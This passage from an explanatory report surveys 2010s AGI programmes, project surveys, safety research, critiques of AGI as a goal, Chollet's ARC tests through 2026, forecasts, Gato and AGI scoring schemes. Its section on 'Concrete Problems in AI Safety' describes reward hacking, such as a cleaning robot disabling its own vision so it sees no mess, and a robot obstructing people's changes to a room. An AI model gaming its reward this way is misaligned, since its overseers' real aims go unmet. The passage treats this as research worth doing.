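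| IBM | Advisers that help people decide; later "broad" AI | Companies and hospitals | Papers, but products for sale | IBM and its customers | Thought general AI was decades away |
| Human Brain Project | Research infrastructure and, for Markram, a simulated brain | Neuroscience, medicine, computing | Shared data and models | Mostly the European Union | Worried about military misuse |
| Baidu and Tencent | Mainly better products | Their users and customers | Papers and some code | The two companies | Baidu's chief scientist called fears "overblown" |

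### A learner, a worker, an assistant or a brain

People with these goals could disagree about whether the same machine was a success. A program that could learn nearly any paid job, but needed a month of training and millions of examples for each one, would be AGI by OpenAI's definition, or close to it. Facebook's researchers, whose roadmap called for a machine that picks up new tasks quickly, would be disappointed. IBM could sell the program to hospitals and banks without caring whether it was general, and a neuroscientist would learn nothing about the brain from it.

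OpenAI's goal also raised the question of who would benefit, more sharply than building an assistant does. If machines outperform people at most paid work, their owners could collect much of the income that workers now earn. OpenAI therefore had to say who would benefit, and created the profit cap partly to back up its answer. IBM was selling tools to people who would keep their jobs, so it could say that its customers would benefit.

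The organisations that made the most ambitious promises needed outsiders' money. DeepMind was a start-up looking for investors when it planned to solve intelligence, OpenAI needed donations and later billions in investment, Markram wanted a large European grant, and IBM was selling Watson. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent could pay for research out of their existing businesses, and they mostly described their aims more modestly. These cases are too few to prove a connection, and people with grand ambitions may also be more likely to start something new.

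The programmes also had different reasons for being open. LeCun needed openness to recruit researchers, while the Human Brain Project's main deliverables were shared data and software. OpenAI was unusual in citing danger as a reason to publish less.

### Two surveys of AGI projects

Seth Baum tried to find every active AGI project in the world for his 2017 paper, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, and counted 45. The three largest were DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI, according to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank Baum runs. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues, including Baum, counted 72.

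Most of that growth came from better searching. For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched Crunchbase, a directory of companies, and GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found many small projects that Baum had missed. They concluded that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, and reported that by 2020, 13 of those had stopped and 15 new ones had appeared.

Fitzgerald and colleagues classed four of the 72 projects as large (roughly 50 or more full-time staff): the three from 2017 and Markram's Blue Brain. Fifty-three had about 15 people or fewer, and some seemed to be one person's hobby. The number of projects is therefore a poor guide to where most of the work was done.

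The researchers also sorted the projects by their stated goals. In 2020, 38 projects had "humanitarian" goals, meaning they aimed to benefit humanity, and 26 had "intellectualist" goals, such as advancing knowledge or building AGI as an achievement in itself. Five aimed to benefit advanced beings, possibly including the AGI. Profit, animal welfare and ecosystems were each a goal of three projects. Nineteen projects had more than one goal, and the researchers could not identify a goal for 18.

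The goals of DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's CommAI were all labelled humanitarian. Those of Microsoft's laboratory were labelled intellectualist, and those of Baidu and Tencent were listed as unspecified. The Human Brain Project had three labels. One was animal welfare, because the project hoped its simulations would reduce the need for animal experiments.

### What the surveys missed

Fitzgerald and colleagues classified goals using only explicit statements by a project or its team. This rule limits guesswork, but only three projects counted as seeking profit, although 45 belonged to companies. The results could also be arbitrary. They classified Xephor Solutions, an Austrian firm, as profit-seeking because it wanted to help its customers "become innovation leaders in their field". They classified Graphen, an American firm that also advertises products for businesses, as humanitarian because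 it wanted to "make an impact in real life".

Fitzgerald and colleagues' main finding about goals was that 26 of the 45 corporate projects claimed to be humanitarian, while 12 of the 15 academic ones claimed to be advancing knowledge. They acknowledge that they probably undercounted profit as a goal. The figures are useful evidence of how companies and universities describe themselves, but much weaker evidence of what they wanted.

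The classification of openness was just as coarse. A project counted as open if it had released any code related to AGI. OpenAI therefore counted as open in 2020, even though it had not released GPT-3's weights. Microsoft's laboratory did not count as open, although another part of the company had released Malmo.

Leaving out most deep-learning research had a larger effect. Fitzgerald and colleagues included only deep-learning groups that explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because otherwise there would have been too many to examine. They excluded Google Brain, whose researchers had helped invent the Transformer three years earlier, because they considered it too focused on narrow AI. IBM appears only in the appendix of excluded projects, for its work on brain-like computer chips.

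A survey of groups that declare AGI as their goal will miss groups like Google Brain. Fitzgerald and colleagues recognised that the field would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning. OpenAI was already betting that it could, and today's leading general-purpose models are all deep-learning systems.

The researchers sorted the projects into four categories by their approach to safety. Eighteen were "active", meaning they did their own work on making AGI safe. Twelve were "moderate", meaning they acknowledged the issue, and four were "dismissive". The other 38 were "unspecified" because the researchers had found too little information to judge, so some of these projects may also have worked on safety.

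DeepMind and OpenAI were rated active on safety, while Microsoft, the Human Brain Project, Baidu and Tencent were rated unspecified. CommAI was rated moderate only because Facebook had helped found the Partnership on AI, an association that expresses concern about safety. Microsoft was also a founding partner, but its laboratory was still rated unspecified. The standard for an active rating was also lenient, since it admitted Susaro, a small company that promised "an unprecedented degree of safety" and whose leader had called the usual doomsday scenarios "logically incoherent".

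### Research on accidents

Published research is better evidence of concern about safety than a mission statement. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, listed five ways an AI system could cause unintended harm. Three of the six researchers worked at Google Brain, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They argued that discussing such accidents did not require extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines.

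"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its main example. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, which is a negative side effect. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision, which is reward hacking. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting it to throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone when it cannot ask somebody about every object. Safe exploration means that it can experiment with ways of mopping but must never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory, a problem known as distributional shift.

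Amodei and colleagues also explained why some obvious remedies fail. To prevent side effects, a designer could penalise the robot for any change from the room's starting state, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing the room too. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box.

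Researchers could also limit the robot's influence over its surroundings, which they can measure in bits of information. Suppose the robot can press a button that cuts off power to a million homes. It has two options, to press or not to press, so the button adds only log₂ 2 = 1 bit to its measured influence, despite the enormous effect. A penalty on influence might even lead the robot to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

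*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original paper's five problems with real cases and looked for aspects that such technical frameworks miss. IBM's Watson for Oncology also looks like a real case of one of the five, distributional shift, because doctors in New York trained it and hospitals in South Korea used it. The problem mattered whether or not IBM was building AGI.

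### Learning from human preferences

A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind worked together on scalable oversight. For many tasks, such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write a suitable reward as a formula, but people can recognise a good result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learned the reward from people's choices.

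Three processes ran side by side. The program practised its task and tried to maximise a reward predicted by a separate set of networks. Meanwhile, the software picked pairs of video clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip, called them equal or said that they could not be compared. The reward networks then adjusted their predictions to fit the choices so far. In its basic form, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

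$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

where R is the total predicted reward for a clip. If clip A has a total of 3 and clip B a total of 2, the chance is about 73%. If the person in fact picks B, training shifts the predictions in B's favour. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

The feedback came from contractors who had read only a sentence or two about each task. They took three to five seconds per answer, so the 700 answers for each simulated robot task took roughly 35 to 60 minutes. The program learned most of the robot tasks and Atari games from between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback, without ever seeing the real reward. People judged less than 1% of its practice. On some tasks it did better than a program that learned from the real reward, perhaps because people gave credit for partial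 progress.

The program also learned tasks that had no score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the program learned to do a backflip from 900 bits of feedback, or roughly 900 choices between clips. Collecting feedback throughout training also helped with reward hacking, because it kept the program from exploiting mistakes in the predicted reward. But the method works only where people can recognise good behaviour. A person can judge a backflip in two seconds, but an expert might need hours to find a flaw in a medical treatment plan.

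### Safety work and stated goals

This joint work is good evidence that both laboratories took safety seriously. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback* that DeepMind had a team dedicated to technical safety and that safety research needed to be "open and collaborative". Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, took part in the experiment. The two laboratories were also rivals, and OpenAI's leaders privately distrusted Hassabis.

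The research also had commercial value. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT to give answers that people prefer. This shows how difficult it can be to separate safety research from product development, though it does not make the original motive less sincere.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found no comparable work on AGI from Microsoft's laboratory, the Human Brain Project, Baidu or Tencent. Microsoft had studied safety extensively in its aircraft research, and the Human Brain Project had discussed military uses of its published science. An organisation that does not expect to build AGI soon has less reason to study its dangers, so the lack of such work does not necessarily show carelessness. Still, every problem on Amodei and colleagues' list can arise in narrow systems.

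Google Brain's conduct would have been hard to predict from its stated goals. It had no declared AGI goal, yet *Concrete Problems* drew three of its six authors from Google Brain. By the time of the 2017 experiment, however, two of the six, Dario Amodei from Google Brain and Paul Christiano from Berkeley, had moved to OpenAI, whose stated commitment to safety may well have helped to attract them.

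### Is AGI a good research goal?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI should not be the guiding goal of AI research. Their paper, *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, describes six "traps" in the field that, in their view, talk of AGI makes worse.

An "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same term and assume that they share a goal. The eight programmes are an example, since Legg, OpenAI and Robin Li of Baidu each meant something different by AGI. A vague goal also encourages bad science, because researchers can present almost any result as progress towards it and need not say what would count as failure.

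Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to definitions that look purely technical but depend on values, such as Legg and Hutter's measure of "universal intelligence". That measure depends on choices to give simple environments more weight and to treat collecting reward as what matters.

A "goal lottery" occurs when money or luck, rather than merit, determines which goals researchers adopt. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI for reducing social and scientific questions to economic value. They also cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to recognise AGI only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The Charter's definition did not mention profit, and a single narrow product could in principle earn that much.

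Developers incur "generality debt" when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general", and distinguish being trainable for any task from already being able to do many. Accounts of DeepMind's game programs often blurred this distinction between a general method and a general system.

Companies promise systems that will affect everyone but seldom let the people affected, or experts in other fields, help choose the goals. The cost of computing worsens this exclusion, because few universities can afford to compete.

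Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more people in choosing them. Their case is strongest on the confusion about what AGI means and weaker on the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which they count as part of the goal lottery. It is weaker there since the worst example among these programmes, Baidu's on ImageNet, involved a narrow task unrelated to AGI.

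They also consider the view that researchers should keep the goal and define it better, for instance by grading AGI in levels, as engineers do with self-driving cars. They reply that many people value AGI because it offers the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They add that the word now has too much cultural weight for a careful definition to control its meaning. But they concede that they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps.

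The best argument for a broad goal is that it helps to recruit people, raise money and decide what to work on, and DeepMind is good evidence for all three. It attracted researchers who wanted to work on intelligence itself, and it could justify spending months on a program that had not won a point at Pong, even though a programmer could have written a good Pong player by hand. The broad goal also gave DeepMind a reason to keep removing human knowledge from AlphaGo after it had beaten Lee Sedol, which would have made little sense if the only aim had been to win at Go.

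The Human Brain Project's broad goal of understanding the brain attracted plenty of scientists and money, but its members could not agree on whether to study behaviour or concentrate on simulation, and the goal did not resolve the disagreement. Specific goals produced some of the decade's most valuable work, including the Transformer and AlphaFold. A broad goal seems to work best when researchers also choose narrower problems where failure would be clear.

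If the field must have one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. They point out that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. But as a goal for a whole field, this is at least as vague as AGI. More than half of the projects in the 2020 survey had already stated a goal of that kind. One of them was OpenAI, whose founders later went to court over what that goal required of them.

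## What the evaluation tasks could show about generality

Five questions help in judging how general a programme's headline result was. Did one trained system perform all the tasks, or did the researchers train a separate one for each? Were the test items new to both the system and its developers? Who was the human baseline? What restrictions applied? Did anyone outside the organisation repeat the result?

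The table gives the answers for one well-known result from each programme except the Human Brain Project, which never set a task for a brain simulation built up from cells.

| Result | One trained system? | Were the items new? | Human baseline | Restrictions | Did outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: DQN on 49 Atari games, 2015 | No, one network per game | No, it practised on the same games | One professional tester | Five-minute games | Yes, many groups retrained it |
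| OpenAI: OpenAI Five beats OG, 2019 | Yes, for one game | New opponents, same game | World champions, over two games | 17 of 117 heroes | The public played it; no outsider retrained it |
| Facebook: memory network on bAbI, 2015 | Mostly one per task | New stories from the same simulator | None | About 150 words | Others ran the same tasks |
| Google Brain: cat detector, 2012 | Yes, for sorting pictures | New to the network, but used to choose its best unit | None | Only "cat" or "not cat" | Partly, by Ng's group at Stanford |
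| Microsoft: Chinese–English parity, 2018 | Several networks combined for one task | New sentences of a familiar kind | Human translations, scored by bilingual raters | Raters saw single sentences | Others had it judged again and preferred people on whole documents |
| IBM: Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Yes, for one quiz | New clues in a familiar format | Two champions | No pictures or sound | No |
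| Baidu: ImageNet, 2015 | Yes, for one task | Hidden pictures, but at least 200 submissions | One person | Two submissions a week, which the team exceeded | No, the team withdrew its paper |

Unlike the items in most of these tests, Watson's clues were new to both the machine and IBM's engineers. But the engineers had known for years that the questions would be *Jeopardy!* clues, and they had designed the system around them. Success on new items of a familiar kind shows that a system hasn't simply memorised its answers, but not that it could cope with a new kind of task. Watson's record in cancer care suggests that it couldn't.

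Outsiders can repeat a result by retesting the finished system or rebuilding it. The public tested OpenAI Five by playing against it. OpenAI itself trained a second version, but few other laboratories could have afforded the computing.

None of these results came from testing a trained system on a kind of task that its builders had not prepared for. GPT-2 came closest during the decade, since OpenAI had not trained it specifically to translate or summarise, but it did both badly.

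### How developers can buy skill

François Chollet, a Google engineer, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) that tests of this sort could not measure general intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill on a task they know in advance. They can build in knowledge, as IBM did when it programmed Deep Blue to play chess, or add training data, as OpenAI did with 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2.

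Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because people aren't born knowing the game and must use general abilities to learn it. But a program may have reached the same skill by a method that is useless for anything else. Chollet's extreme example is a kind of lookup table that stores a vast number of game situations, each with a suitable action. For each new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With enough entries it could play any video game, but if the rules changed, somebody would have to fill the table again.

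Adding more tasks does not solve this problem. If developers know which fifty Atari games will be in the test, they can prepare for all fifty. Chollet also rejected tests that use new levels of a known game, because the levels are just more samples of the same task. He wanted tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen before. Otherwise the test may be measuring the developers' intelligence, as an IQ test would if a programmer solved the puzzles and wrote the solutions into the code.

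Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, his measure is roughly

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

and the full measure averages this over a range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is higher the more the test differs from what the system met in practice. Suppose two programs reach the same skill on equally difficult tests, and each starts with 10 units of built-in knowledge. One needs 10 units of experience and the other 990. Their denominators are 20 and 1,000, so the quick learner scores fifty times as high. A test that exactly repeats the practice has a difficulty of zero, and no amount of skill on it counts.

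This responds directly to Legg and Hutter, whose measure is based on success in many environments, regardless of what that success required. Chollet also rejected their range of all computable environments. He compared human intelligence to physical fitness, which is general only across the things human bodies can do. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points but very bad at finding the longest one. He thought a test should cover the tasks that matter to people and compare machines with people on those tasks.

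Chollet also complained that AlphaZero had no applications outside board games. That was fair in 2019, but in 2022 DeepMind adapted it to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices. Engineers had to adapt it, so this is further evidence that the method is general, but it doesn't answer his point about the trained system.

### The ARC puzzles

With the paper, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In one of its puzzles, the input grid of coloured squares contains a red shape and a blue shape set apart. In the matching output grid, the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. After seeing usually three or four such pairs, the solver gets a new input grid and has to draw the output from scratch, including choosing its size. The solver gets three attempts, and a single wrong square fails an attempt.

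Each ARC puzzle has its own rule. Solving one requires no language or facts about the world, only ideas that young children have, such as that objects persist and can block each other, and how to count to about ten. Of the 1,000 puzzles, Chollet published 800 and kept 200 secret so that developers could not solve those 200 themselves and program in the answers.

The first programs did badly. The winner of a 2020 contest searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations and solved about 20% of the secret puzzles. The best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, according to ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that now runs the tests. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, passed 75%. *PotARCin* (2026) describes the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, as nearly saturated.

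The organisers replaced the earlier test set with a harder one, ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% (ARC Prize, 2025). In results announced on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Chen's system ran offline on hidden puzzles, as EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also notes.

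ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's software, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

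Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. The organisers had expected people to stay ahead on efficiency, which the test measures by counting moves. Machines could now pass Chollet's kind of test too, but ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more open-ended. By December, Faisal reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard set-up with 81.2%, and the organisers were planning ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

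### Objections to Chollet's measure

Chollet's ARC test, which is made of coloured-grid puzzles, may mostly measure skill at such puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this objection and adds that definitions based on performance have the opposite fault, since they can be loose enough for existing systems to pass. Later results somewhat support Chollet, because the models that suddenly did well on ARC also did well at mathematics and programming, which one would not expect if ARC tested only skill at grid puzzles. But performance in these areas could have improved together for other reasons, such as more computing power.

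PotARCin instead questions whether a system that draws the right grid has learned the rule well enough to apply it to close variants. A person who understands, for example, that the red shape moves until it touches the blue one can also say whether a finished grid obeys that rule, but a program that produces correct grids may not be able to.

Chollet's formula is also hard to use. It relies on the same theory of program length as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can calculate it exactly, and Chollet concedes that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge is generally impractical. ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's moves but doesn't measure the player's prior knowledge or experience. Astra had an enormous amount of training. People have a lifetime of experience too, so the comparison isn't absurd, but using fewer moves than a person is only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency. *The ARC of Progress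 towards AGI* (2026) reports that even systems with similar accuracy on ARC can differ in cost-efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

Once a test is famous, developers can prepare for its style even if they never see the secret items. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. It did not train on the test games, but the paper attributes the scores to many separate design and training choices, through which the developer added knowledge to the system. The surrounding software matters just as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the improvement to settings that let the same model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize now publishes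 scores for both set-ups.

The human baseline needs as much care here as it did for Atari. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, reports that the two people who tested the original secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while 1,729 paid online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. A program scoring 80% would be well below the two testers but well above the average worker.

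### What researchers expected in 2016

In May and June 2016, just after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports 352 replies, a 21% response rate. Each date below is the year by which AI would have an even chance of reaching the milestone, according to the combined forecast.

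| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Translating about as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | Probably met close to the date |
| Writing a good high-school essay | 2026 | Met by early 2023, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Driving a truck | 2027 | Driverless trucks began commercial trips in Texas in 2025, on one route |
| Matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | About 2050 | Met in 2025 |

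The Putnam forecast was the worst of these. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. The best student had scored 90. A year later, as Faisal mentions, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a far harder problem than any in the contest.

A forecast of an even chance by 2026 is compatible with success in 2023, so one early result does not make it a bad forecast. A more serious problem is that the answers depended on the wording. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Others were asked a nearly identical question, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and gave an even chance within 122 years. Answers also varied by where respondents had studied. Those who had studied in Asia expected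 machines to outperform people at all tasks in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes a late-2019 follow-up in which researchers forecast several milestones earlier than before but still put human-level AI at around 2060. Language models reached the essay and Putnam contest milestones within about three years of each other, though the researchers had spread the milestones over decades, as if each skill would need its own breakthrough. Results from the 2010s gave little warning of this because nearly every system that beat people had learned a single task.

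### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, DeepMind's attempt to put many skills into one network. Gato is a Transformer with 1.2 billion adjustable weights. Reed and colleagues converted text, squares cut from images, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints into one long sequence of numbers. They then trained the network to predict the next piece of text or the next action, much as OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word.

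Gato learned games by imitating recordings of specialist programs rather than by trial and error. DeepMind had trained most of these programs on one task each. Before a test, Gato usually received part of a successful demonstration, which showed it what to do.

With one set of weights, Gato could caption pictures, chat, stack blocks with a real robot arm and attempt 604 simulated control tasks. On more than 450 of those tasks, it scored more than halfway between random play and the single-task program it had learned from. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games and more than doubled it in 11, but the single-task programs were still better. A separate network that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari beat the human score in 44 games, so at this size, training on many kinds of task reduced Atari performance.

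Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's developers, responded to a sceptical article by tweeting "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He thought AGI would come from making networks like Gato bigger, faster and better supplied with data and memory. Gary Marcus, who had also criticised DeepMind's game programs, replied that scale would not fix the basic unreliability of these networks, and pointed to mistakes in Gato's captions.

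Unlike DQN and AlphaZero, Gato used one trained system to perform hundreds of tasks. But DeepMind scored it on tasks it had practised, so those scores don't show how well it could handle new ones. Reed and colleagues also held back four tasks and gave the network a little training on each. Earlier practice helped with some of them but not with Boxing, an Atari game. Gato was a general system, but by Chollet's standard there was only slight evidence that it was intelligent. De Freitas was closer to right about scale than Marcus, although the evidence came mainly from language models, which learned far more from text than from recordings of games.

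### Two later ways to score AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and six colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by how well they perform and, separately, by how many tasks they can do. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" the top 10% and a "virtuoso" the top 1%, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Each grade has a narrow and a general version, and the general version requires performance at that level across a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills.

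Among systems from the 2010s, Morris and her colleagues rated AlphaZero superhuman, AlphaGo a virtuoso and Watson competent, all within narrow domains. ChatGPT's performance at its best task was far less impressive than AlphaZero's, but they called it an emerging AGI because of its breadth. Their scheme makes it difficult to claim that a victory at Go is halfway to AGI. They did not settle which tasks count, though, and left the choice of a test for later work.

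*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory of human abilities to divide intelligence into ten parts worth 10 points each, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability, out of 10 points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
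|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The separate scores are more useful than the total. A system that could never remember anything new might still score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but it would struggle to learn a job. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and left out physical skill, so OpenAI's robot hand would get no credit for its dexterity. Stronger models than GPT-5 now exist, so its score of 57% is no guide to what AI can do in late 2026.

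Almost no system from the 2010s would have scored 10 points or more. Watson could have answered many of the questions on history and science, but perfect general knowledge is worth only 10 points. Microsoft's speech recogniser would have earned part of the score for hearing, and a network trained on ImageNet would have earned a small part of the score for vision. AlphaZero would probably have scored close to zero, because playing board games is not one of the ten abilities. GPT-2 could have attempted more of the questions than any of these systems, but would have got most of them wrong.

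An engineer could have combined all these programs behind one interface and added up their scores. The total would have been higher than any single program's score, but none of the programs would have become more general.
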